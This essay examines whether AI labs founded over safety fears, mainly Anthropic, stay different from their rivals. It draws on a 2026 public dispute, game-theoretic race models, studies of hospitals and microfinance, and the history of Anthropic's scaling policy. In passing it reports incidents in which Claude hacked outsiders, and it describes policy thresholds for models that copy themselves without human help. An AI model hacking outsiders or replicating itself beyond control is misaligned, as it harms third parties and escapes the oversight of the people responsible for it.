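# Do AI Labs Founded over Safety Fears Stay Different from Their Rivals?

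## The dispute and how it can be tested

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in part because they thought OpenAI took too little care over the dangers of advanced AI. Others have founded AI companies for much the same reason. Most of these companies now compete with one another, and with Google, for customers, capital and staff. People who follow the industry disagree about whether the original motive still affects what the companies do.

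In October 2026 the disagreement became a public exchange between Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The leak of a draft federal AI bill prompted the exchange. *Politico* published the draft, which Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices, on 16 October. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It would also override, or preempt, part of state law on AI safety. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and that it might make a dangerous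 release legally harder to prevent than under existing law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied point by point and promised changes to the wording, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But on 19 October Calvin wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He listed nine things Anthropic had done that, in his view, made it look like any other AI company. Amodei replied on 21 October with his own list of nine.

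*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Calvin's list in full. Four items concern scale: an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, and the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called all this ordinary business and pointed out that it came before September 2026, when he publicly called for the industry to slow down.

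Calvin also objected to two changes in Anthropic's safety rules. The company had rewritten its main safety policy and dropped a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. It had also published a weaker document alongside that policy which, Calvin said, placed no binding limits on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both changes, saying Anthropic needed the flexibility.

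Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better, and he took responsibility for them. All three concern what the company told the government and the public. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders; Anthropic later walked the letter back. Another was the remark "you can't do safety from second place", made after a set of White House accords on AI. The third was the draft bill. Mowshowitz still reads Amodei as thinking that a company should accept some errors of this kind.

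Amodei's own list consists of decisions that, he says, made AI safer and cost Anthropic money or position:

- support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular
- biological safeguards strict enough that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude
- holding back general release of the powerful Mythos-class models from February until June 2026
- an essay calling for binding regulation
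- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- long public reports on risks and models
- a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises the standard for everyone by showing that care is possible. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, meaning that its models are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Building such models takes enormous amounts of computing power. So on Amodei's account, much of what Calvin complained about is part of the strategy.

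Both lists could be entirely accurate, since a company can sign vast computing deals and also turn away Chinese customers. Calvin was mostly asking whether Anthropic had become like other AI companies and whether it had gone back on its word, while Amodei was mostly answering a question about sacrifice. Making progress requires separating these questions, which is easier if we know what the founders said at the start.

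### What the founders said they would do

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, says that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and that they left OpenAI partly out of concern that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. (Kahn dates the founding to 2020; the usual date is 2021, the year of the company's first funding round.) In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving. All of this comes from the people who left, who have an interest in how their departure is seen.

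OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders left, was itself known for caution. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls thinking of OpenAI as a lab mostly concerned with not ending the world, so a breakaway that meant to be even more cautious and less commercial was hard to take seriously as a business. Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to $10 billion.

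*Two Anthropics*, a 2026 essay on the company's strategy, says the founders believed that labs that care about safety have to be at the frontier, and that competition over safety would then push other labs to improve their own. Amodei (2026) puts the plan more gently in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that refusing to build AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless, so the founders looked for a "middle way". They would build carefully, still succeed commercially, and make safety something on which companies compete. He says they have tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". The plan rests on a belief that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces to his years before Anthropic, that the size of the danger depends heavily on who builds the systems and how. If that belief is wrong,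 a careful lab at the frontier mostly just adds to the number of labs there.

The company also made a political promise. As Hashim describes it, the company would make sacrifices and push for tough regulation even against its own interests, and its place at the frontier would get it a hearing in Washington. Because of that promise, a draft bill caused more anger than a chip team did.

Anthropic is a spinoff, a company started by people who left an existing company in the same field. It is also a safety-motivated lab, an AI developer whose founders gave the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. OpenAI is a safety-motivated lab too, since its founders spoke in 2015 of keeping powerful AI safe and out of the hands of any single company. So is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 with the stated aim of building nothing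 else until it had built a safe superintelligence. In 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and started xAI, which he presented as a safer alternative to the existing labs.

Such founders can formalize their intentions in two ways. One is to form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests, though the law leaves them wide discretion over the result. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The other is to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the developer will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Calvin objected to that rewrite.

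When a group leaves a lab over safety, people with similar beliefs about AI risk also become concentrated in the same organisations. This sorting complicates every later comparison between labs. Suppose the most worried tenth of a lab's staff leaves and starts a new lab. The new lab is now much more careful than the old one, but part of the gap exists because the old lab became less careful when they left, even though nobody changed their mind. A wide difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 would therefore not have shown, by itself, that the industry as a whole had become safer.

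### Three tests

The sections that follow put three questions to each kind of behaviour, and put them to every lab.

**Does the lab still do what it promised?** This test compares a company with its own past. Drift is a change away from what the company promised or did at its founding. Measuring it requires a promise specific enough that someone could show it had been broken, such as a commitment to stop under stated conditions. "Prudence over profit" is too vague, since almost any decision can pass for prudent. Anthropic first made detailed written commitments of this kind in the RSP, more than two years after its founding, so drift is easier to measure from 2023 than from 2021. Calvin's complaint about the RSP is strong on this test. Amodei's reply about flexibility may be a good reason for the change, but the change is still drift. The complaints about chips and computing deals are weaker,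 because the founders' plan called for a lab at the frontier and a lab cannot stay there without them.

**Do rivals without that founding motive do the same?** If they do, the motive is not needed to explain the practice. Those computing deals are more relevant to this test, since any company at the frontier needs computing power, whatever its founders believed. Publishing a safety framework also no longer distinguishes one lab from another. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that it "and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Companies that came to AI from another business, such as Google and Meta, are better comparisons for Anthropic than OpenAI, because OpenAI's founders also gave safety as a reason for starting it. Commentators usually compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

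**Does the lab give up anything for the practice?** A company that cares only about profit will still adopt safe practices that are profitable, and many are when the customers are businesses. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's clients in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure, and Amodei himself speaks of "synergies" between safety work and what businesses want to buy. Such work is no less useful for being profitable, but it is weak evidence of motive. A practice is stronger evidence if it sets a lab apart and makes it lose revenue, time or market position.

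Amodei framed his list with this third test in mind, and it is the right test to choose, but it has two difficulties. First, the estimate of how much a company gave up usually comes from the company itself. Amodei says that the wait over Mythos probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and an outsider would want some independent evidence of that. Second, giving something up is weak evidence of a company's values if the company had no choice. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a substantial amount in the cases on the list and sees no nefarious scheme behind any of them, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

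### Becoming alike from either side

Organisations converge when the difference between them shrinks. Convergence is easily confused with drift, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a careful lab tests each model for eight weeks before release and its rivals test for four. If competition leads all of them to cut three weeks, the careful lab has drifted badly but the gap is unchanged. If the rivals go up to eight weeks, the gap has closed even though the careful lab has kept its word. If the careful lab comes down to four, it has drifted and the gap has closed, which is roughly what Calvin thinks has happened.

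For a company whose stated plan was to pull its rivals upward, then, looking like them could be a sign of success. A small instance came in September 2026. Amodei's essay on slowing down committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would do the same, as Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts. That was a pledge on social media and not yet a practice, but if OpenAI carries it out, the two labs will have become more alike through the less careful one tightening up. (Which of them is the less careful is, of course, one of the things in dispute.)

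Timing helps show which labs changed, but it is weaker evidence of why they changed. *Two Anthropics* points out that similar safety frameworks at rival labs do not prove that the rivals followed Anthropic's example, because all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators and could have written similar documents independently.

A California law, SB 53, takes this further. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers that do not comply face fines. Labs must now file the same documents whether their leaders fear AI or dismiss its dangers, so their conduct has converged without a change in their beliefs. This leaves less evidence for the second and third tests, because publishing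 a framework used to be a choice that revealed something about the company and is now mainly a sign that it obeys the law.

Labs still choose what to do beyond the legal minimum and what kind of law to ask for. In KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was hard to tell where many AI companies would stand on safety, then added "Never Anthropic". Wiener was thanking a supporter, so his praise is somewhat weaker evidence. Asking for rules also doesn't always go against a company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that binds everyone may suit whoever is ahead.

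Laws can also lead labs to converge on lower standards. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's leaked draft stronger than the main bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If Congress replaced strict state rules with looser federal ones, a careful lab could still do more than the law required, but its rivals could do less than they must today.

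## How competition changes what a careful organisation does

A lab whose rivals take fewer precautions has to decide how cautious it can be and still compete. The best-known model of that decision is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that appeared two years before OpenAI was founded. Every team in the model would rather avoid a disaster, but most risk one anyway, so the model is a fair way to study how competition affects a well-meaning lab.

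### A race between two teams

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

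A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival's winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility, since a lab with e = 0.5 might just expect to lose half of what it hopes for if a rival wins.

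Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The last case is probably closest to today's labs, which publish test results and can try each other's released models.

Suppose there are two teams and the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by D. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the rival must make up the whole lead by dropping precautions, so it needs a safety level just below s − D. If it does this it wins, and its expected payoff is also just below s − D. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the rival can expect s(1 − e). So the rival stays behind as long as

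s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, capped at 1, and still win. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and a rival whose enmity (e) is 1, the limit is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity is 0.5, the limit is 0.6. If it is 0.2, the formula gives 1.5, so the leader can be completely safe and still win.

In the middle case, a leader that insisted on safety of 0.8 would raise the chance of disaster to about 50%, compared with 40% if it had been less careful. The rival could then win with safety just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

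The e in D/e is the rival's enmity, which is easy to miss because the paper gives every team the same enmity, although a footnote mentions different enmities as a possible refinement. The leader's own values do not appear in the formula. Even if the most worried people in the industry founded the leader, its level of safety depends on the size of its lead and how badly the rival wants to beat it, as long as the leader intends to win.

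The number of teams also matters. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the paper's formula gives a two-thirds chance of disaster with two teams and five-sixths with five. A careful spinoff adds a team, which increases the danger in most versions of the model, though there are exceptions when teams know only their own capability. To make up for that, the spinoff would have to reduce other teams' enmity or change how the race works. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a proposal for firms to promise in advance to share extreme profits, so that losing the race would cost them less.

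### A leader that binds itself first

In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the teams choose at the same time. The founders of a safety-motivated lab might instead hope to commit irreversibly to complete safety and let the rival respond. The arithmetic below extends the model to that case and does not appear in the paper.

If the leader binds itself to s = 1 and the rival's enmity is greater than D, the rival overtakes with safety of about 1 − D. The leader loses the race but still gets something if the rival's AI works, namely (1 − its own e)(1 − D). Had it raced, it would have won with safety D/e, which is also its expected payoff. So binding pays the leader when

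(1 − leader's e)(1 − D) > D / rival's e.

With a lead of 0.3, this gives:

| Rival's enmity | Leader's safety if it races | Chance of disaster if it races | Chance of disaster if it binds itself | Binding pays if the leader's own enmity is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | no need to bind |

Restraint does a lot of good when the rival is desperate to win, and even a leader with some interest in winning would choose it. It does only a little good when the rival is more relaxed, and only a leader that hardly cares who wins would choose it then. With a bigger lead, restraint can do harm. If D is 0.4 and the rival's enmity is 0.5, a leader that races wins with safety of 0.8, while a leader that restrains itself loses to a rival with safety of 0.6.

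This is a problem for labs founded out of distrust. Someone who leaves a company because its leaders seem careless or dishonest will probably mind a great deal if that company wins. In the model's terms, the founders' enmity is high, and high enmity makes binding a bad deal. Amodei's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" is close to a statement of high enmity. So fear of what others would do with the technology can lead a lab to want precautions yet be unwilling to fall behind in order to take them.

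The case for binding also depends on there being only two teams. Suppose a third team sits 0.1 behind the rival and every team's enmity is 1. If the leader drops out, the other two race each other, and the new front-runner can keep its lead only by holding its safety level to 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 90%, against 70% if the leader had kept racing. At least five companies are now building frontier models, so this is a serious objection to one lab stopping alone. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to stop alone. The objection would be weaker if the third team were far behind, because binding would then work much as it does with two.

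Binding must also be irreversible, or at least the rival must believe it is. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has not bound itself in the model's sense. A law or a contract with an outside party would come closer to doing so.

The model also assumes that both teams agree about the danger. Real labs disagree about it, which is why safety-motivated labs exist. Suppose again that the leader has a lead of 0.3 and the rival has an enmity of 0.5, but the rival now thinks a disaster is only half as likely as it really is. The most safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the level at which the rival could not overtake even by abandoning every precaution. A careful lab therefore has less room to be careful when its competitors are less worried than it is, and sorting tends to produce such competitors.

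### When safety sells, and when the race goes on

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down and that customers never reward one. Some later models relax the second assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers that skip precautions move faster, but the public may find them out, in which case nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing from that round. If discovery is likely enough, even a purely commercial firm has a reason to be careful. This reasoning fits safety that business customers can see, such as resistance to data leaks, much better than it fits dangers that nobody can observe until they happen.

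It also matters who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains but doesn't affect its competitors, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster that ruins everyone. Real accidents could fall anywhere between the two. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that one bad accident, an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless lab's mistake would then hurt careful labs too, and each lab would suffer only part of the harm it caused.

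The assumption that the race has a single finish line may be the least realistic, since frontier labs release new models every few months and second place earns billions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models a contest in which arriving early improves a lab's odds but does not guarantee a win. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the main commercial prize 55% of the time. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

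Gan compares three labs racing with the same three labs under a single binding limit on research. The racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, get through the most dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the limit that would be best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the racing figures from a published scenario as inputs, so they are not estimates of real danger. The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way, which is a large omission for a company like Anthropic because revenue pays for its computing power. The comparison is still useful because it separates two reasons for haste. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the labs are competing for a prize. Removing only the competition lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while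 removing only the first reason lowers it to 33%.

Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint imposed on all. When one lab cuts back to the level that would be best for everyone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A voluntary agreement would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Competition would also partly offset compulsory precautions. If all three labs had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, up from 5%, they would look more careful but race harder, putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

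Labs that agree on a common rule limiting what they build may break competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs even from lawful agreements. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because its model lets firms watch each other and react. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold (the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle) rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with the threshold,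 even though they care only about profit. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be self-sustaining.

If that is right, restraint at the frontier would not by itself show that a lab had kept its founding motive, since selfish firms would also hold back once they were frightened enough. The motive would matter more in the middle range, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. A lab that could convince its rivals that it would really slow down might tip the industry towards pacing, but convincing them is hard, and secrecy makes it harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is more difficult to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, since a cheat can build a lead before anyone notices.

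Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half when no capabilities are known and two-thirds when every team knows them all. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect cheating and respond. Real labs act repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But labs can observe each other's released systems much better than their unreleased ones, so the conditions for mutual restraint are only partly met.

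### Likeness without a race

Organisations can also come to resemble each other when no rival is forcing them to cut corners. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published an article on why organisations in the same field grow more alike. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the idea came partly from seeing colourfully dressed students dash into bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

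DiMaggio and Powell named three reasons organisations become alike. The first is coercion, which includes law and the demands of anyone an organisation depends on for money. The second is imitation, which they expected to be strongest where nobody is sure what works, because copying a successful competitor is easier to defend than guessing. The third is the professions, whose members share a training, move between the same employers and take their idea of normal practice with them.

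Each of these is easy to find in AI. SB 53 is coercion in this sense. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, and that kind of uncertainty encourages copying. Researchers at rival labs have often studied or worked together before. Any of the three could spread a careful lab's habits to other labs or erode them.

### Nonprofit hospitals among for-profit ones

Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and they have competed for only a few years, so older industries offer larger samples. American hospitals are especially useful because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals have treated the same kinds of patient in the same cities for decades.

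Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) reports the most discouraging result for anyone who trusts in founding missions. It compares how public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in California responded to the same change in incentives, a federal programme that paid general hospitals several billion dollars over five years to increase care for the poor. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differed far less from each other than from public hospitals. Public hospitals differed partly because local governments cut their subsidies when the new money arrived. Virtually none of the money led to more medical care, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*.

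That study compares types of owner, while a follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2002), deals more directly with competition. Duggan used a change in financial incentives to compare nonprofit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals to those in areas with few. The nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours responded significantly more to the incentives. Differences in their finances and in other observable features of the areas did not explain the gap.

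*Hospital ownership and medical services* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2009) examines which services hospitals choose to offer. Their earlier working paper, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007), describes the work most fully. It covers general hospitals in American metropolitan areas from 1988 to 2005, with about 46,000 yearly observations and 45 medical services, which Horwitz and Nichols sorted by profitability. They counted a market as heavily for-profit if for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of it, and as lightly for-profit if they had less than 10%. They compared nonprofits in the two kinds of market, adjusting for hospital size, local population, insurance and the number of competitors.

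Nonprofit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery, which paid well, and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans. They were 6.0 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care and 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV/AIDS treatment, both of which tended to lose money. Home health care went from profitable to unprofitable after Congress cut payments in 1997. Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours had been more likely to offer it before the cuts, and they cut back on it more afterwards.

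Horwitz and Nichols favour the explanation that a nonprofit hospital tries to provide as much care as it can, using its profitable services to pay for the others. When a for-profit competitor takes the profitable patients, the same mix of services loses money, and the nonprofit has to change the mix. It then behaves more like its competitor, though its goal has not changed. Horwitz and Nichols's results fit less well with the idea that nonprofits try to meet the needs of the whole community, because such hospitals would offer more unprofitable care where their neighbours offer less.

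Part of the effect could still have another cause. For-profit hospitals choose where to open, and they may choose places where profitable services would have flourished anyway. Horwitz and Nichols tried several definitions of a market and got much the same answer. But when they relied only on changes within each city over time, which is a harder test, the support was weak. (For-profit shares change slowly, so that test had little to work with.)

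The nonprofits still differed from the for-profits. In an earlier study of more than 30 services in urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000, Horwitz found that types of hospital specialised according to how profitable the services were, and that different objectives explained this better than different costs of capital. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, found that rural nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services and reacted less to changes in profitability, though having for-profit neighbours shifted them in the same direction as in the cities. These results are hard to reconcile fully with Duggan's finding in California. Perhaps a hospital drops an unprofitable department less readily than it pursues a new payment. The hospital studies together suggest that competition narrows the difference between mission-driven and commercial organisations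 without removing it.

### Lenders to the poor

Microfinance institutions lend very small sums to very poor people. Many began as charities and later sought profits or outside investors, and critics accused them of "mission drift", or moving to better-off customers. The criticism grew when the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public and a handful of people made $450 million.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm tested the accusation that microfinance lenders drift away from serving poor people. They used data from outside rating agencies on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size, since poorer people borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were moving away from rural areas, women and group loans.

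They found no drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan did not grow over the decade, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled, and older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Lending to groups and in rural areas rose. The only sign of drift was a weaker preference for lending to women.

The average masks differences between lenders. Those with higher profits per customer made larger loans, as did those with higher costs per customer, and the link with costs was stronger. A small loan takes nearly as much work as a large one, so an inefficient lender has a strong reason to look for borrowers who want larger loans, while an efficient one can earn a return and still serve the poor.

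The evidence for the reassuring finding is limited. Most lenders sought a rating to improve their access to funding, so the sample may not be typical. The agencies usually obtained only about four years of data on each lender, which is too short to follow it from its idealistic beginnings to maturity. The average loan size could also have stayed low because lenders that made smaller loans joined the sample late, while some of the others drifted toward larger loans.

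### What carries over to AI labs

The mechanism in the hospital studies probably carries over best to AI labs. A lab can keep its founders' beliefs and still change what it does, because precautions take money and competitors affect how much the lab has to spend. Frontier labs are more exposed to this than most organisations, since the computing power for each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If labs behave like hospitals and lenders, the careful ones will keep precautions that are cheap or that customers pay for, and will be slower to give up their mission than cynics expect. The precautions most at risk are expensive ones that rivals do without.

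A gap of five or six percentage points in hospital services is weak evidence of how much testing a lab will skip. There is some reason to think labs face more pressure. American law forbids nonprofit hospitals to distribute profits to owners and exempts most of them from tax, while Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has shareholders who expect a return. Many microfinance lenders could rely on donors to cover their losses, but no donor can pay for a frontier model.

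The hospital evidence also gives little support to the theory of a race to the top. Horwitz and Nichols found no systematic difference in the services offered by for-profit hospitals with many nonprofit neighbours and those with few. The influence they detected ran mostly from the for-profit hospitals to the others. But a for-profit hospital has no reason to copy a money-losing service from a nonprofit, whereas a lab might well copy a safety technique that is cheap and improves its product.

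According to the founders of the safety-motivated AI labs, one lab's failure of restraint could destroy its competitors too. Hospitals and lenders face no comparable shared disaster. When a hospital closes its psychiatric emergency unit, some patients suffer and competing hospitals may have to take them in, but those hospitals do not risk destruction. The shared risk in AI gives labs a reason for mutual restraint that hospitals and lenders never had, but it also makes each failure of restraint much more dangerous.

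Drift is also much easier to see in a hospital or a lender than in an AI lab. Researchers can count hospital services and measure loans, and they had records on hundreds or thousands of organisations. Outsiders can count the days a lab waits before a release or the customers it turns away, but they have no similar measure of how hard it looked for dangers before declaring a model safe. A lab under pressure could cut back on this search first, without breaking a published promise and without outsiders noticing.

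## Safety commitments that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies can all rewrite their safety frameworks, so none has bound itself in the race model's sense. Several of the frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's duties depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's first such clause, in 2023, covered almost nothing less severe than a global emergency. By 2026, its strictest precautions applied only if rivals took similar ones or were far behind. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so outsiders can date most of the change exactly.

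### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) organised the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions they required. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

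Anthropic had to take some precautions, mainly security against theft, before it trained such a model, and others before anyone used it. If it became able to build a model before it could take the required precautions, it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release until the precautions were in place. It also promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that the next rules would be ready in time.

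The first version also ruled out the excuse that rivals were doing worse. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and it could lower a model's level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable and start a "race to the bottom".

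Anthropic made one exception, for an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules substantially after consulting governments. A commercial competitor's weak testing programme would not have qualified as such an emergency.

### More room for judgement

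The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. In return, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

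This is close to the reasoning that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. It entered the policy sixteen months before the rewrite that Calvin objected to, so if the test is drift, the competitor clause had already drifted by 2024.

Other changes gave the company more discretion over testing. It replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and it extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. In its public record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking. The lapses were small and the company disclosed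 them itself, but it responded to the missed deadline partly by allowing more time between assessments.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance. On 14 May it issued version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Anthropic may well be right, but it first activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month, and narrowing a standard just as it starts to apply invites suspicion.

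Version 2.2 was still strict about what had to happen at a threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If it could not meet ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which standard it had missed. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until Anthropic's security was good enough.

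### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. It had pushed the company to build filters that block help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

But the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Studies in real laboratories gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. And some of the precautions for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's example was the top security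 standard of the research organisation RAND, which is designed to stop the most capable attackers' highest-priority operations. RAND called meeting that standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic justifies its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly by pointing to its rivals. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This is essentially the third team's problem in the race model.

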